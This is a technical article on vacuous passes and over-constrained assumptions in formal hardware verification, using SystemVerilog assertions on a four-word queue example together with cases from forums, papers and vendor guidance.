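An assertion can pass on a faulty design even when the search reaches its trigger, if the search ends before the consequent is due. On the faulty four-word queue, a search over cycles 0 to 4 reaches C2 in cycle 4 and P1 passes, but the violation appears in cycle 5. C3 guards against this mistake, because on a correct design it can't be complete until the consequent is due. The repaired queue first completes C3 in cycle 5, so the bound for P1 should be at least 5.

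An engineer can settle an undetermined cover by raising the bound, although each added cycle makes the formula larger. If the queue's depth is a parameter, it may be easier to build the design with a four-word queue, for which a run of five cycles is enough. The result then applies only to the small queue, and extending it to 100 words takes a separate argument.

Proving that the event never happens would also settle the question, but this can be hard even for small circuits. Under A2, plain induction fails on C2, as it does on P2, because it starts from counts that the real queue never reaches. Using more cycles doesn't help here, since the count can stay at 5 for as long as pushes and pops arrive together.

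### Asserting the opposite consequent

An old sanity check needs no cover property. The engineer copies the assertion, reverses its consequent and expects the copy to fail:

```systemverilog
N1: assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
      push && !pop && count == 4 |=> count != 4);
```

On the repaired queue with free inputs, P1 passes and N1 fails. The counterexample to N1 is a run in which a push arrives while the queue is full and the count stays at 4, so it is also a witness for C3. On the faulty queue, P1 fails and N1 passes. Under A1, both assertions pass. For both to hold, a push into a full queue would have to leave the count both equal to 4 and different from 4, so the usual conclusion is that no such push occurs.

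A case on Cadence's user forum qualifies that conclusion. In *IFV PSL , using VHDL comparison operator*, Jentil asked why an assertion and its opposite had both passed in Cadence's formal tool. (PSL is a property language similar to SVA.) The tool had already reported the trigger of both assertions as reachable, but a reply gave the standard explanation, that the trigger can never occur.

A second reply, from a user called JoergM, explained how this can happen: two assumptions may contradict each other only after the trigger has occurred. Here is the same situation on the queue:

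```systemverilog
D1: assume property (@(posedge clk) push && count == 4 |=> pop);
D2: assume property (@(posedge clk) push && count == 4 |=> !pop);
```

A run can push into the full queue in cycle 4 without violating either assumption, because both concern cycle 5. A tool that searches only through cycle 4 therefore reaches C2. After that push, no legal cycle 5 exists, since `pop` would have to be both high and low. P1 and N1 pass because no legal run continues past the push to violate them, and C3 is unreachable for the same reason. If both assertions pass, the engineer can conclude only that no legal run contains the trigger and continues to the cycle in which the consequent is due.

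Jentil had not yet run the tool's trace check, which, like C3, looks for a complete witness. The check failed when Jentil switched it on. Jentil later reported that after work with this check, the assertions failed and the team found real design issues. The thread doesn't identify the constraint responsible, so JoergM's explanation is plausible but unconfirmed for that design. Either way, the trigger check had passed even though the proof was hiding design faults, and the trace check exposed the problem.

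### Finding out why a trigger never occurs

An unreachable antecedent has four common causes: the engineer wrote the wrong trigger, the design lacks the behaviour, the clock or reset is set up wrongly, or an assumption forbids the trigger. An engineer can usually identify the cause with three experiments.

The first covers the constant `1'b1`, using the assertion's own clock and reset condition. The tool should reach this immediately, because any legal cycle outside reset satisfies it. The second repeats the cover of the trigger, keeping the normal reset sequence but removing every other constraint, including inputs tied to constants and fixed configurations. The third covers the trigger in a small separate module where `push`, `pop` and `count` are all free inputs, so the queue's logic no longer restricts them.

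| Cause | Any cycle outside reset | Trigger, constraints removed | Trigger on free signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock or reset set up wrongly | unreachable | unreachable | reached |
| An assumption forbids the trigger | reached, unless the assumptions contradict each other | reached | reached |
| The design lacks the behaviour | reached | unreachable | reached |
| The trigger contradicts itself | reached | unreachable | unreachable |

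A clock or reset error usually affects every property at once. *Conditional Statement in Assertion Property* describes a formal setup in which all the properties passed because the clock and reset connections were swapped. The team noticed only when property coverage showed that the tool had covered nothing. On the queue, the same swap would connect the reset signal to `clk` and the real clock to `rst`. Reset typically goes high once at the start and then stays low, so after that `clk` would have no rising edge to trigger the assertions. Contradictory assumptions also make every cover unreachable, but removing those assumptions makes the covers reachable again.

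If the trigger becomes reachable only when constraints are removed, at least one of them was blocking it. That constraint may still be correct, because the queue's real sender may obey it, in which case P1 has nothing to check in that system. Finding the responsible constraint is a separate task, and Verification Academy's *Minimizing Constraints to Debug Vacuous Proofs* calls it laborious when there are many constraints. The article also says that most bugs missed by model checking on industrial designs can be reduced to a failing cover.

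Suppose the designer had written `do_push = push && count < 3`, so that the queue refuses its fourth word. With no assumptions, C1 and C2 are unreachable, and P1 and P2 pass. The trigger is reachable on free signals, so nothing is wrong with its logic, but the design never produces the state the trigger describes.

A trigger that misstates the specification gives the same pattern. An engineer who thinks the queue holds five words might write `push && count == 5`, a condition the repaired queue never reaches. No experiment on the circuit can distinguish these two cases, because the difference lies in what the queue is supposed to do. Under the specification, the queue holds four words, so the first case is a design fault and the second is a mistake in the property.

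For a longer trigger, JoergM recommends checking the sequence in parts. If the tool can reach `a` but not `a` followed by `b`, the engineer looks at the logic that drives `b`. For P3 under A1, the step the tool cannot reach is the second push. `push` is an input, so no logic in the queue drives it, and only a constraint can be holding it low.

A mistyped trigger that requires `push && !push` is easy to confirm because it is unreachable even on free signals. Cases involving more elaborate property features can be much harder to resolve. wangjiawen, a user of the Verification Academy forum, had an assertion that passed with a good witness. Its trigger was a signal `a`, then a `b` carrying tag 1, then a `c` carrying tag 1. To cover tags 1 to 7 with one assertion, the user stored the tag of `b` in a local variable and compared it with the tag of `c`. SVA keeps the value of a local variable for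 a single evaluation attempt. The tool reported the new version vacuous.

The user was nearly right that the general trigger must be reachable because the version for tag 1 was. The general version captures the first non-zero tag after `a`, whereas the tag 1 version could skip other tags and wait for a 1. The general trigger could therefore be unreachable even though the tag 1 trigger is reachable, but only if no legal run includes a response with the same tag as the first one after `a`, which would be strange for a design of this kind.

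The other evidence suggested a problem with the tool. Its analysis found no constraint related to the vacuity. It returned the vacuous verdict in 2 to 3 seconds but took about 30 seconds on the version that passed. It had used a different proof engine for each version, and when the user made it run the new version with the passing version's engine, the proof ran for hours without finishing.

Adding an assumption that the tag was below 8 made even the original assertion vacuous. According to the user, the design produces only tags from 1 to 7. If so, this assumption excludes no runs and can't make a reachable trigger unreachable. Either the user was wrong about the tags or the tool reported the trigger incorrectly. The vendor's engineers had no explanation, and the thread ends with the user suspecting a fault in the tool. The user worked around the problem by generating seven assertions, one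 for each tag, which also lets the tool cover each tag's trigger separately.

### What the checks cost

Covering the antecedents adds one search per implication, or one per prefix. A tool that already builds an automaton for the property can avoid these extra searches. *Temporal antecedent failure* (2007), the conference paper that introduced the automaton-based check, calls detection "extremely easy". For the 2015 journal version, Ben-David and colleagues measured negligible overhead, including the time to compute the explanations.

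The thorough check, which replaces every part of the property in turn, can be done efficiently for CTL, a branching-time logic, although it appears to need much more computation. *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (Purandare and Somenzi, 2002) gives an algorithm that works from the innermost parts of a formula outwards. In a single pass, it computes the set of states in which each part holds, for the original formula and all the altered versions. Polarity determines which of two such sets contains the other, so the tool can use one result as a starting point for the next. In the worst case, the work still grows with the square of the formula's length.

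They tested the method on 588 properties of 88 models, using the academic model checker VIS:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Properties that passed | 470 of 588 (80%) |
| Altered formulas that also passed | 547 of 2,880 (19%) |
| Properties with at least one vacuous pass | 100 of 588 (17%) |
| Models with at least one vacuous pass | 35 of 88 (40%) |
| Properties flagged by the 1997 IBM check | 34, in 8 models |

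In most cases the thorough check took about as long as plain model checking, and it was clearly faster than checking the altered formulas one after another. Purandare and Somenzi call the results preliminary. They plot the times without giving an average, and only for models where plain checking took more than one second. A few models, such as `vending`, had altered formulas that were harder to check than the originals.

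The 100 flagged properties are 21% of those that passed. This is close to IBM's figure of 20%, but that figure is for first runs under the narrower definition. On the VIS models, IBM's check applied to 411 properties and flagged 34, or 8%.

Reading the alarms may take longer than computing them. Six models accounted for 375 of the 547 vacuous passes. One model, `philo`, contributed 40 from a single passing property. Purandare and Somenzi concede that some alarms are noise. For example, the alarms for a property of the dining philosophers, a standard exercise in sharing resources, only showed that a shorter formula would have the same meaning. They still judge that most vacuous passes led to better verification, but they support this with case studies rather than a count.

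Purandare and Somenzi's best example is a floating-point multiplier called Fpmpy. All the antecedents could occur, so a cover of each one would have succeeded, and the IBM check reported no problem. One property required valid inputs at the start of a computation to give a valid output. When the tool replaced the property's smallest parts one at a time, 20 of the 24 altered versions still passed. By examining these, Purandare and Somenzi found that the environment never assigned a value to the input `start`, that an overflow could corrupt the top bit of the exponent, and that the output was valid in every cycle, so the property's antecedent was unnecessary.

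Fpmpy is evidence against relying on trigger covers alone, although they produce fewer irrelevant alarms. It is reasonable to cover every trigger first, since an unreachable trigger makes the proof worthless, and then run the thorough check on the most important properties, where someone will have to read the extra alarms.

The low overhead in VIS depends on computing sets of states, which bounded model checking doesn't do. Simmonds and colleagues point out that the straightforward method for bounded checks may need another run for every variable in the property. They reduce the number of runs by examining the solver's proof that no counterexample exists. If a variable appears in none of the clauses the proof used, it had no effect, and the tool can report it as vacuous without another run. The same holds if, in every cycle, the variable appears only in clauses from the design or only in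 clauses from the property. A third test follows the structure of the whole proof and catches more cases, but in their experience the second was best for speeding up the check.

These shortcuts can show that a variable is vacuous but not that it matters. Simmonds and colleagues give the example of two independent circuits running in parallel, where p always holds in one and q always holds in the other. The property "p always holds, or q always holds" is vacuous in both variables, because either half is enough to make it true. If the solver proves the first half, p is essential to that proof, so the tool needs another run to show that the property would hold whatever p was.

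## How assumptions about the environment exclude the failing behaviour

The cause of an unreachable trigger is often an assumption that someone had good reason to write. Without assumptions, a tool reports runs that could never happen. Engelhardt demonstrates this with a game in which the player presses buttons to cross a dangerous map, and asks the tool for a run that ends in victory. The first run takes one step because most registers have no initial value, so the solver starts the game in the "won" state. Once an assumption makes reset active at the start, the tool finds a 15-step run that uses a debugging unit to change the player's position. It finds a real 36-step route only after a further restriction rules out the debugging unit.

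Whether an assumption is right depends on the specification. A1 is wrong for this queue. If the specification instead made the sender responsible for checking that there is room, the missing check for full would not be a fault, P2's five-push counterexample would be a false failure, and adding A1 would be the correct way to exclude it.

*The importance of complete signoff methodology for formal verification* points out that engineers soon discover assumptions that allow too much. An assertion fails, and the engineer finds the illegal input in the counterexample. When assumptions are too restrictive, assertions pass, so the engineer has no counterexample to examine.

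### Where a run stops counting

*Exploiting Constraints in Transformation-Based Verification*, a 2005 paper by Mony, Baumgartner and Aziz on an IBM tool, counts only the cycles of a run before the first one that violates a constraint. An assertion failure in those cycles is a real counterexample, but a failure in the violating cycle or later is not.

If two assumptions contradict each other from the start, no cycle counts and the pair hides every possible fault. (A language model has written such a pair too.) Some projects need contradictory assumptions on purpose. Agrawal, in *Formal verification of Macro-op cache for Arm Cortex-A77, and its successor CPU*, describes checks at the processor company Arm that needed conflicting constraints. In simplified form, the solution looks like this:

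```systemverilog
assume property (@(posedge clk) en1 |-> input_a == 1);
assume property (@(posedge clk) en2 |-> input_a == 0);
```

The tool chooses the switches `en1` and `en2` freely at the start of a run and then holds them constant. Each check applies only when its own switch is on. No run can have both switches on, but each check still has legal runs. If both checks applied regardless of the switches, no legal run would remain, so both would pass vacuously.

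Other conflicts arise only in certain states. Suppose the sender transmits in bursts of at least six words, which the engineer describes as follows (`push [*6]` means six cycles in a row with `push` high):

```systemverilog
A3: assume property (@(posedge clk) $rose(push) |-> push [*6]);
```

A3 and A1 together restrict the receiver, although each is an assumption about the sender. If a burst starts with an empty queue and the receiver pops nothing, the queue is full after four pushes. A3 then requires a fifth push but A1 forbids it, leaving no legal next input. A burst can therefore finish only if at least two words leave the queue before the sixth push. This hides any fault that needs a whole burst to arrive while the receiver is stalled.

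A dead end is a state with no legal next input. Mony and colleagues note that some methods treat dead ends as user errors, but several property languages permit them and engineers sometimes create them deliberately. A tool therefore might not report one. Some commercial tools also trim dead ends, which removes the cycles leading up to them.

The cycle in which assumptions conflict can decide whether a fault is visible. D1 and D2, which respectively require and forbid a pop in the cycle after a push into a full queue, conflict in cycle 5. The faulty queue's count also reaches 5 in that cycle, so P2's failure is ignored and P2 passes. If the conflict came one cycle later, P2 would fail under the IBM rule. YosysHQ warns that the opposite problem can occur in SBY, where an unclocked assertion may fail before a clocked assumption takes effect.

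### Inputs that the proof never tries

A1 and A2 each forbid an input in one particular state. An assumption can also forbid a combination of inputs altogether:

```systemverilog
A4: assume property (@(posedge clk) !(push && pop));
```

An engineer might write this in the belief that the sender and receiver take turns. Suppose the designer has tried to repair the queue with `push && count != 4` and left out the exception for a simultaneous pop. The design now drops a word that it should accept. This assertion describes the correct behaviour:

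```systemverilog
P4: assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
      push && pop && count == 4 |=> count == 4);
```

With free inputs, P4 fails after four pushes followed by a simultaneous push and pop, because the count falls to 3. Under A4, P4 passes vacuously. P1 and P2 also pass, and all of P1's covers succeed, so anyone who wrote only P1 and P2 would see no warning.

### Assumptions on the design's own signals

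An engineer who knows that the count should never exceed 4 might offer that fact to the solver as help:

```systemverilog
A5: assume property (@(posedge clk) count <= 4);
```

A5 states the same condition as P2, but with `assume` instead of `assert`. In the faulty queue, a push into the full queue raises the count to 5, which violates A5, so the tool discards the run just as the fault appears, and P1 and P2 both pass. The trigger cover C2 succeeds under the IBM rule, because the count is still 4 in the cycle of the push. A5 excludes runs only when the design is faulty, since the count in the repaired queue never exceeds 4.

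ZipCPU made this mistake systematically, with a method the blog had recommended earlier. The method was to prove a small module first, then turn its assumptions into assertions and its assertions into assumptions when proving its parent. In the Skynet example, this turned "the output is never high" into an assumption. The output is high exactly when the input has the forbidden value, so the assumption ruled that value out, and the tool proved that the parent never supplies it.

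The blog's author had not kept count but saw problems in many proofs that used the method, and guessed that the rate might be thirty percent or more, depending on the design. This is one engineer's impression of one method, but better figures on how often over-constraint hides real bugs are hard to find. *The importance of complete signoff methodology for formal verification* reports no over-constraints in its results section and attributes all four missed bugs to searches that stopped too early, although its description of the method reports that removing over-constraints exposed bugs.

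YosysHQ recommends placing assumptions on a design's outer inputs and outputs rather than on internal signals. But an assumption on an output can still restrict the inputs, as Skynet shows.

An engineer sometimes has to replace part of a design with an assumption, for example when two signals depend on each other within the same cycle, forming a loop that solvers handle poorly. In an example from YosysHQ's *Unexpected behaviour FAQs*, two such signals satisfy x = a + y and y = c + x when both control signals are 0. The engineer can break the loop by letting the solver choose x and assuming that x equals a + y. Together, the two equations imply that a + c = 0, so an unconditional assumption would silently exclude every run in which a + c is not 0 in a cycle where both control signals are 0. YosysHQ's version applies the assumption only when the control signals make the loop stable, and adds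 an assertion that the unstable combination never occurs.

### Why unrelated logic can hide a failure

A counterexample has to satisfy every assumption in force, including those that have nothing to do with the assertion it violates. Suppose the queue's test environment also contains a timer:

```systemverilog
reg [3:0] timer = 0;
always @(posedge clk) timer <= timer + 1;

A6: assume property (@(posedge clk) timer < 5);
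```

The timer is not connected to the queue, but it reaches 5 in cycle 5, so no legal run can continue past cycle 4. P2's earliest failure is in cycle 5, so P2 passes on the faulty queue. According to YosysHQ, when an assumption hides an unrelated failure, it is normally because the design can't progress without violating the assumption.

If two parts of a model share no registers, logic or inputs, an assumption about one can hide a failure in the other only by leaving the first part with no legal run as long as the failing run. Otherwise, a failing run of the queue, for example, could be combined with a legal run of the timer of the same length to give a valid counterexample. SBY's check that a legal run of each length exists would therefore expose A6.

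That check can miss the problem even when the timer and the counter share only an input. If the timer advances only when `push` is high, a run without pushes is legal forever, so the check succeeds. But the fifth push takes the timer to 5, which is illegal, and the count can't exceed 4 without at least five pushes, so P2 passes again.

### Liveness assumptions that conflict

Liveness assertions usually need assumptions of their own. A full queue can't release a word unless the receiver eventually asks for one:

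```systemverilog
L1: assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
      count == 4 |-> s_eventually do_pop);

F1: assume property (@(posedge clk) s_eventually pop);
```

F1 applies in every cycle, so it requires pops to keep occurring throughout the run. Such a requirement is often called a fairness constraint. Wahl's *Fairness and Liveness* describes fairness constraints as conditions on whole executions that the verifier assumes and the implementation is expected to enforce.

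Suppose another engineer, who is checking a power-down sequence, adds the assumption that the receiver eventually stops for good:

```systemverilog
F2: assume property (@(posedge clk) s_eventually always !pop);
```

No infinite run satisfies both F1 and F2, so every liveness assertion passes. A finite run can't expose the conflict, because another pop, or the last one, could always come later. The tool can still find legal runs of every finite length and reach its covers. A bounded search still finds P2's five-push counterexample on the faulty queue, which makes the setup appear to work.

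A liveness assumption can also exclude the runs that expose a fault in the design. Suppose the queue locks up when full and ignores all further pushes and pops. L1 fails under F1, as it should. But if the engineer had written F1 with the design's internal signal `do_pop` instead of the input `pop`, every run that stayed locked would violate the assumption. The tool would discard those runs and prove L1.

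Replacing liveness with a deadline avoids conflicts that appear only in infinite runs, but the engineer has to choose the deadline. According to the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, a long deadline may keep the proof from finishing, a short one causes false failures, and choosing between them is about as difficult as finding the right fairness constraints. Agrawal used a counter that restarts after progress or after any event the engineer does not want to check, and the check fails if the counter reaches a threshold. A restart condition that is too broad can hide a hang, because the counter never reaches the threshold if the hung design keeps restarting it.

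### Constraints outside assume statements

A reviewer who searches the code for `assume` will miss constraints that engineers impose in other ways. For example, an input can be tied to a constant where the test environment instantiates the design:

```systemverilog
queue dut (.clk(clk), .rst(rst), .push(push), .pop(1'b0));
```

With `pop` tied to 0, nothing ever leaves this queue. Suppose the designer had remembered the check for full but forgotten the one for empty. A pop from the empty queue would change the count from 0 to 7 and violate P2, but the proof never considers such a pop, so P2 passes. P1 also passes, with its trigger fully exercised. Engelhardt shows the same effect with a single exclusive-or gate with inputs `a` and `b`, proving that the output equals `a` when `b` is 0, which is also true of an OR gate.

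Engineers also shrink parameters and fix configurations to make a proof easier. Suppose the queue has a parameter for its depth, and its repaired check compares the count with that parameter:

```systemverilog
queue #(.DEPTH(4)) dut (.clk(clk), .rst(rst), .push(push), .pop(pop));
```

If the chip uses a depth of 8, the three-bit counter can't represent a full queue, so the check never triggers and the eighth push without a pop returns the count to 0. The proof at depth 4 is valid but doesn't reveal this fault. Agrawal reduced tables inside an instruction fetch unit to two entries and limited the instructions to about ten. According to Agrawal, 99% of bugs in such tables don't depend on a specific entry, so reducing the tables is sensible for finding bugs. But with so few instructions, the team could not verify some of the designer's assertions about decoding.

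Reset settings can remove a whole class of runs:

```systemverilog
assume property (@(posedge clk) !rst);
```

ZipCPU uses a similar line to show how an assumption shrinks the set of states. On the queue, such a line would hide a missing `if (rst) count <= 0`. The declaration initialises `count` to 0, so the queue works until somebody resets it while it holds words. P1 and P2 would pass non-vacuously despite the bug. SBY gives reset signals no special treatment, so the engineer must describe the initial reset. YosysHQ advises leaving reset unconstrained afterwards where possible, to catch bugs that follow a later reset.

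The `disable iff` clause removes no runs, but it switches an assertion off in part of them:

```systemverilog
P2c: assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst || overflow)
       count <= 4);
```

If `overflow` goes high whenever the count passes 4, P2c can never fail. The ordinary `disable iff (rst)` can have the same effect when the design resets itself after an error. ZipCPU's *Answer to Quiz #19* (2022) explains that the tool checks a clocked assertion on the clock edge after the failing cycle, and a reset that is high then cancels the check. A supervisor circuit that resets the queue immediately after an overflow would therefore prevent P2 from failing. On an assumption, `disable iff` instead suspends the restriction, which allows more runs.

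In equivalence checking, an input constraint can make two different circuits look the same. The tool feeds the same inputs to two versions of a circuit, for example before and after an optimisation, and tries to prove that their outputs always match. Under A1, it reports the faulty queue and the repaired one as equivalent, because they differ only in how they handle a push without a pop when the queue is full, which A1 forbids. Mony and colleagues observe the same effect when a tool merges gates that always have equal values, where constraints generally make more gates appear equal. In their three-input example, a constraint that forces at least two inputs to 1 also fixes one gate at 1 and another at 0. Without the constraint, the second gate can take either value.

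### A proven limit and a queue that can fill

A1 passes most of the checks a careful reviewer would try. Suppose the reviewer has the faulty queue, A1, P2 and C1 (the cover of a full queue), but not P1.

| Question | Answer under A1 |
|---|---|
| Is there a legal run of every length? | yes |
| Can the queue become full? | yes, in cycle 4 |
| Can the tool reach every count from 0 to 4? | yes |
| Does P2 still pass if its condition becomes false? | no, so the pass is not vacuous |
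| Would the tighter limit `count <= 3` hold? | no |
| Is the proof limited to a number of cycles? | no, induction proves P2 for runs of any length |

Every answer is what the reviewer would hope for from a correct queue. A correct queue has five possible counts and four combinations of its two inputs, which makes 20 situations. A1 excludes two of them, a push into the full queue with a pop and one without. The faulty and repaired designs behave differently only in the push without a pop, so A1 excludes the one situation that would distinguish them.

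A stronger assertion doesn't expose the fault under A1. The engineer could write a correct reference counter and require `count` to equal it in every cycle, which would catch every fault in the count if the inputs were free. The assertion still passes on the faulty queue because the two counters change together. The pass isn't vacuous, since both counters do change and either could have been wrong.

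P1 would reveal the omission because its trigger cover, C2, is unreachable, and the reviewer can ask why the assumptions rule out a push into a full queue. The reviewer gets this warning only because somebody wrote an assertion about that event. An engineer who deletes P1 because it passes vacuously also removes the only sign of the over-constraint.

Vacuity checks can therefore miss an over-constraint that excludes the runs in which the design fails. They miss it when no assertion's trigger occurs in the excluded runs, as with P2 under A1, or when the trigger also occurs in the remaining runs, as with P1 when `pop` is tied to 0.

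### Constraints added to make a proof finish

Engineers sometimes over-constrain a design to get proofs, rather than because they misunderstand the environment. Safarpour (2018), in *Formal fundamentals*, recounts a meeting with a customer of Synopsys, which sells verification tools. The customer had not been getting enough proofs, so he "added some constraints, got all proofs and moved on". He wanted to turn inconclusive and bounded results into full proofs, and he took the green check marks as confirmation that the design had no bugs.

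Safarpour compares the design to a square of 100 by 100 cells, each of which might contain a bug. A constraint that keeps both coordinates below 10 reduces the search from 10,000 cells to 100. The tool finishes sooner because it skips the other 99% of the square, but a count of proven properties doesn't show this.

Vendors sometimes recommend this kind of restriction. Siemens' *How to Reduce the Complexity of Formal Analysis* (2018) suggests halving an address range, repeatedly if necessary, when a proof does not finish. It does not mention the need to check the other half. A decoder that ignores the top bit of an eight-bit address would select the same location for address 128 as for address 0. The assumption `address < 128` would hide this bug because it excludes every address with the top bit set.

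The same article suggests letting an input take any value in the first cycle and then holding it constant. This excludes runs in which the input changes, but Siemens limits the technique to assertions that do not depend on the data's value. Siemens also warns that irrelevant assumptions can slow a proof, because the tool must include the logic they refer to.

A restriction is legitimate when the engineer is looking for bugs and draws no conclusion from a pass. Mony and colleagues explain that a failure found under a restriction is also a failure of the unrestricted design, but a proof under the restriction may not hold without it. The patent *Over-constraints for formal verification* describes software that looks for such restrictions automatically by identifying signals that stay constant throughout a counterexample.

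Agrawal describes a productive example from Arm, where the team expected no full proofs when it started. The team shrank the tables and made every access to the address-translation table succeed by default. The second change cut the time to reach some covers to less than a quarter of what it had been. Formal verification found about two fifths of the bugs discovered at that level of testing, and about a sixth of all the bugs in the fetch unit. The team also ran the tool separately with failed translations enabled, because the default mode made the logic that handles them unreachable.

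SVA provides the keyword `restrict` for these temporary restrictions. In a formal run, it has the same effect as `assume`, but Engelhardt recommends it for limits on the search so that readers know the statement doesn't describe the environment. Simulators check assumptions but ignore restrictions, so a simulation that violates a restriction won't report an error for it.

### Splitting a proof into cases

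Restrictions can support a full proof if the engineer uses several that together cover everything. Let A be the set of runs that the genuine assumptions allow, and let B₁ to Bₙ be the runs allowed by each of n restrictions. If the tool proves a property under every restriction, and

A ⊆ B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ … ∪ Bₙ,

then the property holds in every run of the design that A allows. Safarpour describes this as the systematic form of over-constraint that advanced users practise.

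The cases must cover whole runs, and it is easy to cover only the values of a signal. Suppose an engineer splits the proof of P4 according to `pop`:

```systemverilog
Case 1: assume property (@(posedge clk) pop);
Case 2: assume property (@(posedge clk) !pop);
```

Each assumption applies in every cycle, so neither case includes a run in which `pop` changes, even though one of the two conditions is true in any single cycle. The incorrect repair described earlier, which drops a push even when a pop makes room, fails P4 only in such a run, because the queue has to fill without pops and then receive one. In the first case the count never rises above 1, and in the second no pop occurs, so P4 passes in both and the fault goes undetected.

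A safer split puts the condition in the assertion's trigger and leaves the inputs free. P1 and P4 do this for the rule that a push into a full queue leaves it full. One covers pushes without a simultaneous pop and the other covers pushes with one, so together they cover every push into a full queue, whatever happened in earlier cycles. This saves the tool less work, because it still has to check every sequence of inputs that can fill the queue.

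Assuming that a signal keeps one value for an entire run works if the signal really is constant, as when the circuit board fixes a configuration pin at 0 or 1. The engineer proves the property once for each value. If software can change the setting while the circuit is running, the two proofs leave out every run in which it changes.

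## Detecting over-constraint and finding the assumption responsible

An engineer can look for over-constraint before examining any assertion, because over-constraint depends on which runs the constraints allow (the legal runs). They first check how long a legal run can last, then whether legal runs include the events in the specification, and finally whether the constraints make any of the RTL unreachable.

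### How long legal runs last

Cadence's patent *Method for providing information associated with an over-constrained event* describes two ways constraints can leave too few runs. The constraints may contradict each other, like the pair in which one requires a push in every cycle and the other forbids a push in any cycle. They may also conflict with the design, like A6, which requires a timer to stay below 5 although the RTL makes it count up.

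To find the cycle in which legal runs end, the patent uses a cover property whose condition is always true, repeated for a number of cycles:

```systemverilog
R8: cover property (@(posedge clk) 1'b1 [*8]);
```

R8 is unreachable only if no legal run lasts eight cycles. The method tries lengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until a cover fails or time runs out, then uses binary search to find the exact limit. With A6 in force, the covers succeed at lengths 1, 2 and 4, fail at 8 and 6, and succeed at 5. Legal runs therefore end after cycle 4, one cycle before P2 would fail on the faulty queue.

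Legal runs should last at least as long as the bound for a bounded proof, or longer than the specification's longest sequence of events for a full proof. But a run in which nothing happens can also meet these requirements. *The Role of Coverage in Formal Verification, Part 2* (TeamVerify, 2011) gives an example from Cadence in which an engineer wants to assume that an input `a` goes high, stays high for one to five more cycles, and falls as `b` rises. The first version of the assumption requires a new pulse in every cycle, so `a` must be high and low at once and no legal run exists.

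The second version starts a pulse only when `a` is high. Runs in which `a` stays low are now legal at any length, so the length check passes. But every cycle in which `a` is high starts another pulse, which requires `a` to be high in the next cycle too. Once `a` rises, it can therefore never fall, but it is also required to fall within six cycles. Cadence's tool found this dead end by simulation, and a cover of one complete pulse would also have exposed it. The third version removes the problem by starting a pulse only when `a` rises.

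Length checks can't detect the conflict between two liveness assumptions, F1, that pops never stop, and F2, that they eventually do. Cadence suggests turning the fairness constraint into an assertion and checking it under the other constraints, and treats a failure as a sign of over-constraint. That test is too strict. A free input can stay low forever, so F1 fails as an assertion even with no other assumptions. Asserting the opposite of F1 gives a clearer answer. If the tool proves from the remaining assumptions that pops eventually stop, no run can satisfy both those assumptions and F1.

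### Covering the events in the specification

The second check needs a list of events that must be possible. The list should come from the specification, because one derived from the assertions will omit whatever they omit. The table gives six such events for the repaired queue under five of the constraints from earlier sections.

| Event | A1 | A2 | A4 | `pop` tied to 0 | `rst` held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
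| The queue fills | reached | unreachable | reached | reached | reached |
| Push into a full queue, no pop | unreachable | unreachable | reached | reached | reached |
| Push into a full queue with a pop | unreachable | unreachable | unreachable | unreachable | reached |
| Pop from an empty queue | reached | reached | reached | unreachable | reached |
| The queue fills, then drains through pops | reached | unreachable | reached | unreachable | reached |
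| Reset while the queue holds words | reached | reached | reached | reached | unreachable |

Each constraint makes at least one event unreachable. (The cover for the last event must omit `disable iff (rst)`, or no constraint would be needed to make it unreachable.)

Tools can generate some of these covers. Cadence describes covers that check whether every port can change in both directions, and others that check whether a queue can be full, empty or more than half full. In the example, the port covers would catch the tied `pop` and the inactive reset, and the full-queue cover would catch A2. The generated covers would miss A1 and A4, because these assumptions forbid combinations that only the specification mentions.

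A5, which assumes that the count never exceeds 4, would pass all six covers even on the faulty queue, because the violation comes only in the cycle after the push. The engineer can catch this by requiring the run to continue:

```systemverilog
C6: cover property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
      (push && !pop && count == 4) ##1 1'b1);
```

On the faulty queue with A5, the tool reaches C2 but not C6. C6 also exposes the conflict between D1 and D2 in the cycle after the push. C3, which covers P1's trigger and consequent, serves the same purpose for P1, but an event with no assertion needs a cover like C6.

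### Dead code with and without the assumptions

For the third check, the tool generates a cover for each statement or branch in the RTL and lists those it proves unreachable, often under the heading "dead code". The heading is misleading, because some of these statements may be dead only under the assumptions. Here is a repaired queue that records dropped words:

```systemverilog
always @(posedge clk)
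  if (rst)            count <= 0;                         // S1
  else if (count > 4) count <= 0;                         // S2
  else if (push && !pop && count == 4) dropped <= 1;      // S3
  else count <= count + push - (pop && count != 0);       // S4
```

Under A1, the tool reports S2 and S3 as unreachable. S2 recovers from an illegal count, which this design never produces for any inputs. S3 handles the push that A1 forbids. The engineer can tell the two cases apart by repeating the analysis without constraints, which makes S3 reachable but not S2. *The importance of complete signoff methodology for formal verification* recommends this comparison and gives a similar example, a `case` statement whose default branch can never execute. A constraint that ties the top bit of the selecting signal to 0 makes more branches unreachable, and an assertion then passes despite a bug in the design.

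A statement that remains unreachable without constraints may be deliberate protection, like S2, or may indicate a design fault. For example, if the designer had typed `count == 5` in S3, the queue could never drop a word there, and S3 would be unreachable in both analyses.

When only the constraints make a statement unreachable, they may still be correct, because the chip may never use that function or the only inputs that reach the statement may be illegal. An engineer therefore has to review each statement the comparison lists. The comparison also requires removing every constraint. If the engineer comments out the `assume` statements but leaves `pop` tied to 0 in the test environment, logic that only a pop can activate will look dead by design.

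More seriously, the comparison can miss a case that the design has no code for. The faulty queue has no statement for a full queue, and its two assignments to `count` are reachable with and without A1, so comparing statements finds no difference. Comparing the counter's values does find one, because A1 makes 5, 6 and 7 unreachable, but an engineer could easily take this as confirmation that the counter respects its limit. Only the cover of a push into a full queue shows the omission, and an engineer has to write that cover from the specification.

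Teams that rely on simulation can use the same idea. *Discover Over Constraints by Leveraging Formal Tool* describes a script that converts the constraints on random stimulus into a form a formal tool can read. The tool then checks whether it can reach the variables' full ranges and the planned coverage targets.

### Reachability in a sign-off flow

*The importance of complete signoff methodology for formal verification* starts its completeness check with this comparison, before measuring how much of the design the assertions test. This order makes sense because an over-constraint would also distort the later measurements. The flow examines the depth of the bounded proofs before the completeness check.

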